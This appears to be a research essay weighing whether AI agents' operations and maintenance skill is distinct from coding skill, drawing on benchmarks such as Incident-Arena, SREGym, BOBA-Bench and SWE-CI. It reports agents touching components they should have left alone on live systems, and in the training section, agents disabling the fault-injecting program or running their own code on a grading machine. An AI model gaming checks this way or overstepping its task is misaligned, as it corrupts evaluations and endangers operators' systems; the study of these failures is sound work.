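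GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tie on coding, but GPT-6 Astra repaired 15 percentage points more of the incidents in *Incident-Arena*. We would expect pairs like this if upkeep were a distinct skill in the dissociation sense. Restraint may explain part of the gap. In a quarter to a third of Fable 5.1's failures, the agent changed something it should not have touched, compared with about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Opus 5 had the same problem as Fable 5.1, and it repaired no more incidents than GPT-5.6 Sol despite scoring higher on coding. However, *Incident-Arena* has only 20 tasks, and each developer's models ran in a different scaffold.

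GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding index comes from only some of the tests. Astra did much better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (56% against 37%) and somewhat better on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a question-answering test (62% against 54%). It scored lower on DeepSWE, which tests building new software features (68% against 72%). So although Astra repaired far more incidents than Sol, it was no better at building features. Terminal-Bench also includes some operations and security tasks, so the coding index already measures a little of the upkeep ability it is meant to predict.

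Operations benchmarks don't always rank models the same way either. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, which scores models on diagnosing recorded incidents, listed GPT-5.6 Sol first in November with 56.2%. GPT-6 Astra was outside the top three, so it scored no more than 52.5%. Astra took fewer steps than any other model, about 13 per task, and may have stopped investigating too early.

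General ability does not reliably predict skill at diagnosis. In the May results from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), the small open model Gemma 4 31B scored 37%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% in the same scaffold. Gemini took 83 steps per task and Gemma took 58. Models that investigated for longer tended to identify extra components as faulty, which lowered their scores.

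### What a high correlation would leave open

Even a correlation of 0.95 between coding and upkeep scores across a hundred models would not show that coding skill causes good upkeep, because more computing power, better data and better training methods tend to raise a model's scores on nearly everything. Statisticians call such a shared influence a general factor.

The five models' Intelligence Index scores correlate with repair at 0.74, almost as strongly as their coding scores do. The two indexes correlate with each other at 0.97, partly because both include Terminal-Bench. Separating the influence of general ability from that of coding ability would require models whose coding is unusually good or bad for their general ability, and these five include none.

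Someone who only wants to predict when agents will manage upkeep may not care about the cause. But a correlation doesn't provide a date. Suppose that the time horizon for upkeep, *U*, is always what the coding horizon, *C*, was *L* months earlier, and that both double every *D* months. Then

log₂ *U* = log₂ *C* − *L*/*D*

If the upkeep horizon trails the coding horizon by a fixed lag and both double at the same steady rate, their logarithms differ by a constant and so correlate perfectly, whether the lag is one month or ten years. At the current rate of doubling, an 18-month lag would mean an upkeep horizon of 75 minutes when the coding horizon is 40 hours.

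Operations scores have risen. In *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the site reliability engineering (SRE) scenarios. The best score on ITBench-AA, which uses a different scoring rule, rose from 47% in May 2026 to 56.2% in November. These scores can't be used to measure a lag, because nobody can convert them into hours of human work. To make that conversion, researchers would have to time engineers on operations tasks, as METR does for software tasks.

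### General coding agents against specialists

If upkeep needed its own expertise, agents built for operations should beat general coding agents that use the same model. *SREGym* offers one such comparison, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both Claude Code and the SRE agent Stratus. In tests without background noise, Claude Code more often got both the diagnosis and the repair right, although Stratus did slightly better on repair alone.

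Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's strength in repair to a mechanism that undoes a failed attempt before trying again. Stratus also filters the logs and measurements before the model sees them, while Claude Code has to find the data sources and write its own queries. As a result, Claude Code used 1.81 times as many tokens and took more than twice as long to reach a diagnosis. But Claude Code, the general agent, was right about the cause more often than the specialist Stratus, whose small advantage in repair disappeared once there was noise.

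*SRE-Marathon* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its two best methods, Keep-agent and the Runbook, rely on explicit rules, and both beat Codex and Claude Code. But specialization alone did not help there. Tian and colleagues also tested OpenSRE, an open-source SRE agent, which scored only 3.7 with Kimi K2.5 and 8.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Codex and Claude Code both beat it with both models.

The workloads probably explain much of the difference. *SREGym* leaves time for open-ended investigation of one problem, while the short wake-ups and overlapping faults in *SRE-Marathon* favor fixed rules. A coding agent could write such rules, so the rules' success is not evidence that coding models cannot do upkeep.

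The scaffold also had much more influence than the choice of model. With Kimi K2.5, *SRE-Marathon* scores ranged from 3.7 to 41.3 depending on the scaffold. Switching to GPT-5.6 Luna in the same scaffold changed the score by 7 points on average, and each model scored higher in some scaffolds. Averaged over all nine scaffolds, Kimi K2.5 scored 20.0 and GPT-5.6 Luna 19.3. The two models are similar in strength, so the comparison understates how much a much better model would help. Still, when each model runs in its own scaffold, a ranking of models on operations is partly a ranking of scaffolds.

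### Maintenance within coding

Maintenance is part of coding and, by classic estimates, accounts for 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. Most coding benchmarks don't test it. They give the agent one request on code that people wrote and grade the result once.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested how agents handle a series of requests on the same code. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never sees the results. A chain is complete if the final code passes all of its hidden tests. On average, ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains.

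Much of that fall comes from small error rates compounding. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each request right would get all 20 right 36% of the time. The models came close to that, completing 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking anything along the way. The 51% figure is higher because later work sometimes repaired an earlier mistake. This mostly supports the intermediate view, that the main difference is reliability.

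Undetected mistakes also made later requests more likely to fail. A request that built on code containing one failed about twice as often as a request that built on code without one, and 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' own code. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 93.9% of requests when no earlier failure remained, 89.4% when one did, 78.3% with two and 69.1% with three or more. Some of this decline is probably because harder stretches of a project produce both more mistakes and more failures afterwards.

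Poorly written code was not the main cause. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that when the earlier requests had all passed their tests, agents did only one percentage point worse, on average, on their own code than on the developers'. The difference was this small even though the paper cites research holding that software gets harder to change as changes accumulate.

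The agents were bad at noticing their own mistakes. They submitted work once it passed tests they had written themselves, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to review finished code, the models judged it correctly 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Telling the agents once that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. It also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked.

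This makes the line between coding and upkeep less clear. Defenders of the distinct-skill view expect agents to miss unreported faults in upkeep, but agents also miss them in coding when they can't see the tests. Whether anything outside the agent checks the work may matter more than whether the work is coding or upkeep.

Unnecessary repairs did little harm on BOBA-Bench. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct work, about 98% of the resulting repair attempts left it passing. Unnecessary changes seem riskier on live systems. On *Incident-Arena*, agents that made no further changes after a full fix passed 70% of the time, while those that kept making changes passed 53%. The second group may have faced harder incidents, so the extra changes may not explain the whole gap.

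### Single scores and long-run results

Tests of single requests can miss large differences in maintenance. On the developers' code, the ten models in BOBA-Bench succeeded at 93.2% to 96.5% of requests, but they completed 39% to 67% of chains. Kimi K3 tied for second on single requests and came ninth on chains.

Small differences in reliability grow over 20 requests, so this apparent split between coding ability and maintenance may not mean they are separate skills. When Cuadron and Gupta counted only requests that did not build on an earlier failure, ranking the models by success rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by chain completion. Some agreement is inevitable because both measures come from the same runs, but a more precise coding test might still predict maintenance well.

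*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more feedback. Each of its 100 tasks covers part of a real project's history, on average 233 days and 71 changes. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and a second agent implements them. Most of the 20 models kept fewer than a quarter of the projects free of regressions, which are failures in tests that previously passed. Only two models, both Claude Opus, kept more than half of the projects free of regressions.

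The benchmark's main score is a weighted average over *N* rounds:

*e* = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γ^*N* *a*_*N*) / (γ + γ² + … + γ^*N*)

Here *a*ᵢ is the share of the missing tests that the code has gained by round *i*, and it is negative if the code passes fewer tests than at the start. A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent's values over three rounds are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Both agents score 0.4 when γ is 1, but when γ is 2 the first scores 0.31 and the second 0.49.

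The ranking of the models changed with γ, which sets how much later rounds count. As later rounds gained weight, GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Chen and colleagues suspect that this reflects differences in the developers' training strategies. If so, models can differ in long-term maintenance even within coding. But newer models always beat older ones from the same developer, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026, as we would expect if self-maintenance is ordinary long-horizon coding.

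Other benchmarks show a similar drop over a series of changes. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a study in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own earlier work across 98 project milestones.

Success at maintaining a codebase might predict success at running a live system better than ordinary coding scores do. Five models appear in both BOBA-Bench and *Incident-Arena*.

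| Model | Chains completed (November 2026) | Chains with a regression | Incidents repaired (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 22.9% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 28.1% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 35.1% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 30.1% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 42.2% | 37% |

The correlation between chains completed and incidents repaired is only 0.37, though with five models this is no more certain than the earlier 0.79. The mismatch is clearest for Claude Opus 5, which broke working code in fewer chains than GPT-6 Astra but was more likely to fail on live systems by changing something it should have left alone. A model that is careful with a codebase may be less careful with a running service. BOBA-Bench put every model in the same scaffold and *Incident-Arena* did not, so differences between scaffolds could also explain the mismatch.

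### Training agents on faults

Developers can train models on operations much as they train them on code. A program breaks a copy of an application in a known way, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when the application recovers.

Both SRE benchmarks could supply such training. Clark and colleagues call a reinforcement-learning training ground the "clear next step" for *SREGym*. They can already combine its fault types with application components in 3,623 ways, about 40 times the number of problems in the benchmark. Tian and colleagues suggest using the *SRE-Marathon* measures as training objectives, because a program computes all of them from recorded evidence. Training on a continuous system could also reward an agent for noticing a fault, which isn't possible when incidents are announced.

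Such training will also reinforce any trick that passes the check. In two older benchmarks, an agent could find the program that injected the fault and turn it off. *SREGym* hides that program and tests the live system instead of its alerts. Even careful designers miss loopholes. In an earlier version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent ran its own code on the grading machine.

A single pass or fail after a long investigation gives the model little information about which steps helped. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a more informative way to rank recorded SRE runs, using the average of two scores. The first is 100 if the agent names the right root cause and 0 otherwise. The second, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent traced the path from cause to symptom. An agent that names the right cause but scores 40 for the path averages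 70. This rewards sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, although a language model assigns both scores and can make mistakes.

Other researchers have begun training models for diagnosis. *AOI* (2026) turns failed runs into training signals for diagnosing cloud systems, and *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) uses small language models.

The most relevant result comes from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company trained the open model GLM-5.3 Flash by reinforcement learning in simulated investigations, which it built from past incidents and real alerts with known causes. According to Datadog, the resulting model, Scout 1.0, beat GLM-5.3 Flash on *SREGym* at its medium setting. It also beat the full GLM-5.3 at less than a quarter of the cost.

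*SREGym* comes from outside Datadog, so the result suggests that practice in Datadog's simulations carries over to other operations problems. It may also show that operations skill can change separately from coding skill. GLM-5.3 Flash and GLM-5.3 completed almost the same share of chains on BOBA-Bench, 51.1% and 51.2%. If Scout still codes like the model it started from, training on operations has created a difference in operations skill between two models that maintain code equally well.

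These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Sugue doesn't give the size of the improvement on *SREGym* or any coding scores for Scout. The training may have improved Scout's coding as well. The result also doesn't show whether the same amount of extra coding practice would have helped as much, which is what the transfer sense is about.

### What a transfer test would need

A direct test would start with several copies of one model. One copy would train on coding tasks and another on live faults, with equal computing power, and both would then take the same upkeep test in the same scaffold. A simple measure of transfer is

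transfer = upkeep gain from coding training / upkeep gain from upkeep training

If coding training added 4 percentage points and upkeep training added 16, the transfer would be 4/16, or 0.25. A value near 1 would favor the view that upkeep is ordinary long-horizon coding, and a value near 0 would mean that upkeep is distinct in the transfer sense.

A third copy should train on something unrelated, such as mathematics. If that also added 4 points, the benefit of coding practice would come from a general improvement rather than a special connection between coding and upkeep. Testing the upkeep-trained copy on BOBA-Bench would show whether training transfers in the opposite direction, including whether practice at confirming that a service has recovered makes an agent better at noticing mistakes in its own code.

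The choice of upkeep test matters as much as the training. The correlations above use scores from incidents that had already been announced, so they measure diagnosis and repair but not noticing problems or adapting to change. A good test would include unannounced faults, long periods with nothing wrong, and slow changes that make old choices worse. Datadog has already trained one of the copies such an experiment needs, and other researchers could train the rest because GLM-5.3 Flash is an open model.
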